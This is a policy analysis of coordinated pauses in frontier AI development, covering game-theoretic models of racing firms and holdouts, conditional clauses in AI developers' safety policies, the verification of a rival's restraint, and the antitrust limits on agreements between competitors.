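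An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that disaster can occur only while at least one firm is still developing. If the hazard rises steadily and profits take the same form as above, two firms that observe each other perfectly will stop when the hazard reaches α, or 30 per cent a year. If they could bind themselves to stop together, they would stop at α − β, or 10 per cent a year.

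When firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, each prefers to stop second. If detection is very slow, both may race forever. With faster detection they do stop, but they may overshoot by an amount that grows with the average delay. A promise to stop after seeing a rival stop can therefore fail even between two willing firms. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, speeding up detection can at first do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped and so is less willing to stop first.

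### A third firm that refuses

Fudenberg and Koh do not model a third firm that refuses to slow down, so this example is inferred from their assumption that risk depends only on the leader. Suppose two leading firms keep pace with the safety threshold at 0.5 units a year, while a third, half a unit behind, refuses to join and races at 1 unit a year. It catches up in 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 year. Until then, its refusal reduces the leaders' profit somewhat but adds no danger. Once it passes them, it alone determines the risk, and the frontier moves another half unit above the safety threshold each year whatever the other two do. If the leaders had paused completely, it would have caught up in six months.

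A laggard's refusal therefore matters little at first but is decisive later. Early on, a refusal is also hard to recognise, because a cooperative firm also races while it is behind. An agreement could allow for this by binding laggards only once they reach a stated level of capability.

The laggard might also decide to slow down once it took the lead. With the profit numbers used here, it would want to do so if the hazard were above 15 per cent, even if its rivals kept racing. Fudenberg and Koh note that one result in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of identical firms: if each sees the others stop at once, even the last one still developing prefers to stop. But a firm that refuses an agreement probably differs from the others in what it stands to gain or lose.

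### Whether the danger adds up

If risk follows the leader, restraint among firms at the frontier has a weakest-link benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that each lab adds to a shared hazard, which makes the benefit additive. Gan's main example has three identical labs and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if all of them race. That probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, since 1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75. If each lab contributes a third of the hazard and the others don't change speed, the two assumptions give very different results:

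| Labs that stop | Chance of catastrophe if hazards add up | Chance if risk follows the most capable lab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| One | 60% | 75% |
| Two | 37% | 75% |
| All three | 0% | 0% |

In Gan's full model, the labs do respond to each other. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only some of that benefit. Each lab races harder when there are more labs, because it bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates. The numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, because the 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and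 Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research.

How much a laggard matters also depends on when its programme stops being dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds up the hazards of a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the first country to finish can make both programmes safe, a twelve-month pause that the leader spends on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. If each programme stays dangerous until it is finished, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent.

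A danger that arises only from unprecedented capability depends on the leading firm, while one like Karnofsky's weapons example spreads as more firms reach the necessary level. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a third kind of risk in a race game for two or more firms, where a firm's unsafe choices can wipe out its own earnings but not its rivals'. In this game, a firm that refuses to slow down may take business from careful rivals without putting them in danger.

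### How long a mutual pause can last

Gan also uses the two-country model to test how long the countries could keep an agreed pause. Both stop capability research, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes research on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to respond the longer the pause lasts, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

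Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time. A breakout that is caught in time leads to a race, worth 1.0. Inspectors find a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, which costs each country 27*m*. The chance that they miss one throughout a response window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Two conditions must hold:

- Cheating must not pay: 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5, which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.
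- Inspection must be worth its cost: 27*m* ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, so *m* can be at most 0.0556.

The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on neither country would pay for enough inspection to deter the follower from cheating.

| Version of the example | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
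|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 months | Never (it starts at 4.4) |

Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control, so 6.89 months is not an estimate for any real treaty. At 6.89 months, inspection is just enough to make cheating unprofitable, and 68 per cent of breakouts would still succeed. The result also assumes that passing the frozen leader is decisive, but in the example a leader that restarted on schedule after 36 months would still finish first.

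Whether the pause can hold also depends on the risks that governments perceive. When Gan replaces the game's milder risks with the scenario's higher ones, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to restart. The shrinking window depends less on these payoffs, because it results from freezing capability while computing power keeps growing.

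### Whether the leader or the laggard refuses

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and pausing to make it safer. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* measures the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states *C*. A state that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability *s*, which the authors set at 0.85, and racing also improves its chance of winning. How much it does so depends on *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures technological uncertainty. If *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state prefers pausing

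- alongside a pausing rival if *C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)](1 − e^(−*B*))*q* − 1, and
- against a racing rival if *C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)](e^*B* − 1)*q* − 1.

With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, these formulas give the following outcomes:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Low *C* | Middling *C* | High *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both race (below 1.6) | Both race or both pause (1.6 to 8.9) | Both pause (above 8.9) |
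| 73% | Both race (below 2.8) | Both race or both pause (2.8 to 4.3) | Both pause (above 4.3) |
| 95% | Leader pauses, laggard races (below 3.9) | None | Both pause (above 3.9) |

A moratorium can therefore be in both states' interest if they consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with losing the race. The paper argues that this perception is growing, but its evidence is open letters, American polls and the creation of government safety institutes, none of which shows what *C* is for any government. The paper's 15 per cent risk is an interpretation of expert surveys. If the risk is 5 per cent, the lowest *C* at which two equal states could agree to pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

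The laggard is the likely holdout in this model, because a leader that pauses keeps most of its chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that could prove or restrict how they are used, reach the opposite conclusion. Their treaty preserves the current balance of power and is worth 1 to each side. A state that leaves and wins the race gets *U*, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first state to leave wins, the treaty is stable if

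*U*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, so the treaty holds if *w* is below 0.74. They apply the same test to joining, where a leading state starts with a higher chance of winning. They write that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join given plausible values. With their main figures it would not, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08. It would join if *d* were above about 17 per cent, or if the laggard offered concessions worth at least 0.08. The laggard could concede that much and still do better than by racing, which would give it an expected value of only 0.27.

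These results are sensitive to *U*. If a win were worth 2 and *d* stayed at 0.1, any state with more than a 56 per cent chance of winning would prefer to race. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, so treating the two as equally bad can make racing look less attractive than it is.

The two models differ on who refuses, mainly because of how they treat the lead. A pause that preserves the leader's advantage gives the laggard a reason to refuse, while a treaty that shares the benefits equally gives the leader one. Negotiators may therefore be able to choose which party they have to persuade by choosing the terms they propose.

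### What a model of unequal firms would need

Gan's three labs are identical, and Roussel and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work. A model of three or more unequal firms would need a separate starting capability, costs and gains from winning for each firm. It would also need a rule for what the remaining firms do when one refuses, so that every possible group could be tested for stability. The firms might also have unequal information, if two partners can inspect each other but not an outsider.

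Such a model should also let followers learn from leaders. In Gan's example, the follower initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's advances, so it slows down too when the leader pauses. A follower that did all its own research would catch up with the paused leader sooner.

Nobody has measured the size of the hazard or the speed at which safety advances, and neither can be derived from a model. How far a firm is behind the frontier is easier to estimate, and it could matter as much as how many firms sign. If three of four firms slowed to half speed and the fourth kept racing, the fourth would catch up in six months if it started three months behind, but in four years if it started two years behind.

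## Clauses about rivals in AI developers' safety promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, requires Anthropic to delay a very powerful model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". Other developers have also written clauses about rivals, including offers of more restraint if rivals do the same and release clauses that permit less restraint if they don't.

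### Offers of more restraint

The oldest of these offers depends on a single rival. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

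No third company could veto OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious leading project and help it, and the leader would not have to promise anything in return. But if one of four developers did this, the other two would still be racing. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the leader was safety-conscious, and a company rarely has a commercial reason to conclude that about a close competitor.

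Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The last row of this table follows from the other rows and is not in the policy itself.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
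|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
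| At least one has such a model, or soon will, and cannot show that the risk is contained | No promise to delay |

A single careless competitor near the frontier therefore cancels both promises to delay, because Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead and not all its close competitors would be careful. In April 2026 the company added that it might also pause in other situations. By July, it wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but this wording does not oblige it to pause.

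Two developers that both promise to match careful competitors could also end up waiting for each other, because neither has to act until the other already has strong safeguards. In the Conditional Commitment Mechanism that Heitzig and colleagues proposed, a central calculation would find the highest level that both offers support, but separate company policies have no equivalent.

Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard avoids both problems, since any one competitor can trigger it and none can block it. GovAI welcomed it as support for a "race to the top" and encouraged other companies to copy it. But the promise applies only after a competitor has acted, and it doesn't cover a safeguard that would burden Anthropic more than it burdened the competitor.

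In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did. This is broader than a commitment that covers only "highly capable" models. Anthropic also said a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, so a refusal abroad could block it. By its own account, nobody could rely on a pause without rules for when it starts and ends and a referee to apply them, but Anthropic proposed neither the rules nor the referee.

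Fortune (2026) thought the companies were unlikely to agree on a pause because three of the main labs were heading for stock market listings, and Anthropic had confidentially filed for its own a week earlier. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that no treaty obliged rivals or governments to accept the same limits. The newsletter Tech Trenches called the statement "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

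That prediction may well be right, but it depends on the holdout continuing to refuse, and a government could force a company under its control to slow down. Even if every rival were willing to slow down today, Anthropic would not have to do so until the necessary verification systems existed. It promised to help build them, and outsiders can check whether it does, so that work is better evidence of its sincerity than the statement.

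Campaigners have asked Google DeepMind for the same kind of offer. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside its London office to demand that Demis Hassabis publicly agree to stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did. Hassabis came close to agreeing when he said "I think so" at Davos four months later, but he did not commit his company to anything.

### A pledge by employees

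A proposal that circulated online in May 2026 was meant to bypass the companies' leaders. Individual researchers would pledge to stop making AI more capable for a set number of months once enough researchers at every frontier lab had made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The provisional list of labs was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal was partly inspired by biologists who had agreed to halt work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

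Researchers would first say in a survey what it would take for them to stop. A website would then publish the number of pledges at each lab without naming the labs. Signatories could see how close the walkout was, but nobody could tell which lab's staff were delaying it.

The staff of any one lab, though not its chief executive, can veto this pledge if too few of them sign. If each of the seven labs independently had an 80 per cent chance of gathering enough pledges, there would be a 21 per cent chance that all seven would succeed. Leaving out the two Chinese labs would raise that to 33 per cent, but some Western researchers might then refuse to take part.

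Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs. Those in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. A walkout would also achieve less as AI systems take over more of the research. The proposal's author argued that the pledges would send a stronger signal than an open letter even if the walkout never happened. That depends on signatories believing a walkout might happen, because otherwise signing a pledge carries little more risk for them than signing a letter.

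### Permission to do less

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, looked unconditional apart from a narrow exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy as a set of protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting", including a commitment to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it.

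The next major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, made this exception much broader. In the May 2025 text, it appears in a footnote. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

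The rival no longer had to be malicious, and Anthropic could act on a forecast of what the rival was about to do. The footnote set no minimum for the lowered safeguards and did not specify when Anthropic would restore them.

As GovAI explains, Anthropic's policy used to start from strong future safeguards that the company could lower if competitors did not match them. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The same behaviour by rivals could produce the same safeguards under either version. But if Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, the new version does not require the strong safeguards that the old one would have left in place.

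Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals do, it will at least maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. These include filters that block dangerous answers and controls on who can bypass them. GovAI calls the unconditional commitments "relatively modest". The safeguards that moved into the recommendations for the whole industry include security strong enough to stop even a state-level adversary from stealing a model's weights.

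In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and conclude that adjusting its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

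Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was looser. It presented some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and whether the company adopted them could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month had no separate exception for rivals, but its most serious category covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same, Meta's model might fall outside that category, and Meta could proceed.

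### Who decides whether the condition is met

| Commitment | What must happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious project nears AGI first | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's footnote, May 2025 | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | The chief executive and a senior safety officer propose the change, and the board approves it |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
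| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close competitors are careful | Usually the chief executive and the safety officer |
| Employee pledge, May 2026 | Enough researchers sign at every lab | Anyone who reads the public count |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Others at or near the frontier verifiably slow down | Not settled |

In every company policy in the table, the company that would benefit from a finding also makes it. Anthropic's version 3.0 adds some checks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk others already create. Anthropic must also publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to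 request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but a reviewer would still know little about what other companies were doing in private.

How much proof a clause requires can matter as much as who weighs it. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival lacks safeguards before lowering its own, so it keeps them when in doubt. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful, so it may go ahead when in doubt. Because Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure, a secretive rival can release it from a delay without doing anything reckless, much as Japan's silence about its battleships helped the other naval powers raise their limits in 1938.

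### When a developer without safeguards reaches the frontier

Suppose developers A, B and C protect their models against misuse, and then D releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. The effect of the others relaxing their safeguards depends on who can use D's model. If every attacker can use it easily, the other safeguards prevent very little misuse, and the argument for freeing A, B and C from their commitments is sound.

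The argument is weaker if some attackers can't get D's model or don't know how to use it. Suppose D's model creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and each further unprotected model adds 4 percentage points. A has a loose release clause and drops its safeguards. B and C may drop theirs only if doing so increases the total risk by less than 30 per cent of its current level.

| Developer that drops its safeguards | Risk before | Risk after | Increase relative to the risk before |
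|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| B | 14% | 18% | 29% |
| C | 18% | 22% | 22% |

Each developer adds the same amount of risk, but each percentage increase is smaller than the last because the total has grown. If A had the same clause as B and C, none of them could have moved, since the first to do so would have raised the risk by 40 per cent. A's looser clause therefore lets all three move, and the risk more than doubles even though B and C both keep to their rules. The same kind of chain occurs in Granovetter's crowd, where changing one person's threshold could change what everyone did.

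The developers could prevent this by always measuring the increase from the 10 per cent that D caused. B would then have to compare 10 per cent with 18, an increase of 80 per cent, and would keep its safeguards. A rule like OpenAI's, that a developer must stay more protective than the careless one, helps less because D has no safeguards, so almost any safeguard would satisfy the rule.

If D later added safeguards, the others would not necessarily restore theirs. A could argue that B and C still lacked comparable safeguards, and B and C could each make the same argument about the other two. To avoid this, a release clause would need to name the developer that triggered it and expire once that developer had adopted comparable safeguards.

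A rival's carelessness is an even weaker reason to relax safeguards when the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model. D's recklessness does not make A's model safer, and each uncontrolled model adds a separate risk. A careless rival can also make some safeguards more necessary. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable thieves outside any credible safety regime, but says members of such a regime need not treat each other as threats. A powerful developer that stays outside the regime can therefore raise the level of security everyone needs while also releasing Anthropic from having to provide it.

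### Would restraint hand over the lead?

Anthropic's defence is that the total danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. When it rewrote its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

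Any developer can make this argument. Each of the four firms in the earlier example might consider itself the most careful, and at most one would be right. If all four act on that belief, nobody slows down or finds out whether the least careful firm would have refused.

The argument also depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind the careless developers are. Anthropic accepts this by promising to delay when it has a significant lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is right, a developer can use part of its lead for caution without falling behind, although outsiders cannot easily check how large the lead was.

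GovAI's commentary, which is sympathetic to Anthropic's position, adds that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the model's release would not have the same effect. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Some critics object to how Anthropic presented the old policy, arguing that if the promise to pause had always depended on rivals, the company could have said so plainly in the main text.

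GovAI nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. It had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the old release clause gave the company a reason to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. GovAI preferred an openly conditional policy to a promise that the company would not keep. But it thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of capability. Like the EU's 20 per cent cut, those promises would still hold if a rival refused to make them.

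## Checking a rival's restraint, and agreeing lawfully

Anthropic has offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same. The offer depends on each developer being able to tell whether the others have really slowed, and on the law allowing competitors to make such a deal, neither of which a company can ensure alone.

### What someone would have to observe

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that when a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and all developers of similar models should pause. They would stop training and releasing such models, restrict access to those already released, and stop publishing related research. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model or published a paper, but outsiders can't see whether it is training a model or using unreleased ones to speed up research.

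| What has to be observed | Who could observe it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Employees, evaluators inside the company, cloud providers | A run that few employees know about, on chips that the company owns |
| Total computing power used | Cloud providers, inspectors in data centres | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
| Unreleased models | Employees, auditors with access | A model that the company keeps from the auditors |
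| Use of AI in the company's own research | Employees, evaluators inside the company | How much faster the research goes because of it |

Computing power is probably the easiest of these to measure, because it needs chips, buildings and electricity. But a company can make progress without using more of it. An employee of METR, which tests AI models, said in a personal capacity that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

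Employees see the most of what happens inside a company. Alaga and Schuett suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, and outside bodies with the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. A frontier training run needs many people, so hiding one from every potential whistleblower would be hard. But a rival might not need to hide it for long if a few months' lead is enough.

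### What audits and embedded evaluators can establish

An outside audit usually tests a particular model, so it can't show that the company has no other model. It can show whether the tested model had a dangerous capability at the time, unless the developer had trained it to pass the test.

An audit also doesn't prove that the company later released the model the auditor tested. According to Alaga and Schuett, the audited version of GPT-4 differed from the one OpenAI deployed. One remedy is a hash, a short code that is computed from a model's weights and changes if they do. A cloud provider could check that the model it runs has the same hash as the audited one. But developers often update models after release, and every update to the weights would need another check.

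Embedded evaluators would work inside the company. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei, in an essay on 30 November 2026, called for legislation that includes independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Unlike someone testing only a finished model, such an evaluator could see whether a training run had started, what each team was working on and how heavily researchers relied on unreleased models.

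Ordinary employees don't see everything either. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft, and it plans to move more of its research into similar environments. An evaluator with an average employee's access might be shut out of the places where a hidden run would happen. Letting evaluators in would create a security risk. Alaga and Schuett doubt that auditors can defend themselves as well as the leading developers can.

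Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as slowing down. Some safety research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, also makes models more capable. A company could truthfully report that it was doing only safety work and still end the pause with a more capable model. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power used for such work and capping how much capability it may add.

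For a conditional commitment, the evaluator must be free to tell the other companies what it finds, because they can't act on findings reported only to the company being evaluated. A yes or no might be enough, and would keep most trade secrets private.

### Anthropic's six weeks

The delay Amodei announced in the same essay shows how little outsiders can check. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay affects an unreleased generation of models and leaves current ones available. Customers and rivals would therefore have seen much the same thing in December whether or not the delay was real.

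An inspector with access to the data centres could confirm that training had not begun. The inspector would need internal plans to establish that Anthropic had meant to begin in November, and even those might not show whether the delay had another cause, such as a late delivery of chips.

A real delay can also slow development less than it appears to. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may keep improving their methods during a pause and then advance rapidly when it ends. Suppose a training run would have taken 30 weeks, and research during a six-week delay cuts the computing it needs by a fifth. The run then takes 24 weeks and finishes on the original date.

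None of this is evidence that Anthropic's announcement was false. The company said it was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, and those employees would know if it wasn't. Anthropic's delay didn't depend on any other company's, so it could take effect without verification. Rivals would need proof only if they made their own delays conditional on Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's proposed measure

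Pachocki's proposal for shared capability limits, published eight days earlier, needs a metric that works across companies. He suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower score means better predictions.

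GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a sample of OpenAI's internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). With natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 40 per cent for the right token. A later model began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 per cent. This range is an extrapolation, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that it is not the limit he wants developers to adopt.

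Pachocki acknowledged that developers train on different data and test on different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Developers also cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, both have a total loss of 700 on the same passage. If A's software cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and B's cuts it into 875, A's loss per token is 0.70 and B's is 0.80. A common minimum of 0.75 would stop A and let B continue.

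An auditor could remove that difference by giving every model the same secret passage and dividing by the number of characters. But a model trained on a lot of similar text would still score better.

Perplexity also doesn't measure the gains developers make after pretraining. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason at length. A limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted any of that progress. Pachocki wants to combine it with other measures, but no other developer had agreed to the proposal when he published it.

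He also admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. To prove their restraint to each other, companies would have to share more of this kind of information, including training schedules and release dates. Antitrust authorities are wary of such exchanges, which can help competitors collude.

### Why an agreement to do less may be illegal in itself

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, examining the market and weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se* (in themselves), and courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall into this group because they are so likely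 to harm competition.

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that rival companies in a coordinated pause would promise each other to hold back models they could otherwise build and sell. If a court treated the pause as an output restriction, the companies could not defend it by proving that their models were dangerous.

The rule of reason might not protect them either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the premise that competition produces better results.

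In his 2025 paper, Felstead notes that courts may decline to apply the *per se* rule to an unfamiliar arrangement, or in an industry such as college sport, where competitors must agree on rules to have a product at all. He also thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would have to expect years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

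### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise their scheme. The last column gives Felstead's assessment of each.

| Version | How a pause comes about | Who checks compliance | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | The public and whistleblowers | Little, because the developers have no agreement |
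| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails a test | The other developers | High, because a court may find it illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | The auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Pausing requirement | The law requires a pause after a failed test | A regulator | None, because the developers are obeying the law |

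Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least because nobody enforces it. They think developers should eventually face a legal requirement, and until then they see the mutual auditor as a promising compromise. They suppose separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but leave the legal analysis to others.

Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. An independent auditor with objective tests would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason, but wouldn't guarantee it. Alaga and Schuett expect that developers might accept such an auditor only if their main competitors did, so the veto problem could return.

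### When a condition looks like an agreement

A company that pauses regardless of what its rivals do has made its own decision. Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit competitors from watching each other and behaving alike, provided they haven't agreed to do so. A conditional promise is harder to present as independent. Suppose Anthropic publicly offers to pause if OpenAI and Google do, and both reply that they will pause if Anthropic does. A plaintiff could describe Anthropic's statement as an offer and the replies as acceptances.

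Economics would help the plaintiff, because courts can infer an agreement partly from conduct that would make little sense for a company acting alone. In the four-firm example, a firm that slows alone ends up at −3, so its restraint is hard to explain unless it had some assurance about the others. Letting a rival's inspectors into its data centres would strengthen the inference. Felstead observes that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also prove that the companies had an agreement.

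OpenAI's charter promises, in a single sentence, both to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and to start assisting it. According to Felstead, OpenAI could probably stop competing on its own. Assisting the project would require the other side's consent, and the arrangement might then become an unlawful agreement.

Alaga and Schuett advise developers to make their commitments independently, to avoid mentioning plans to pause when they warn each other about dangerous models, and not to retaliate against developers that stay out. Companies that followed this advice would face less legal risk in the United States and under similar EU rules, but they could not negotiate a participation threshold, agree on inspections or jointly penalise a holdout.

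### The request for a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The following week Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He did not name Anthropic and said this was his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

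Others thought the companies didn't need permission. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recounts.

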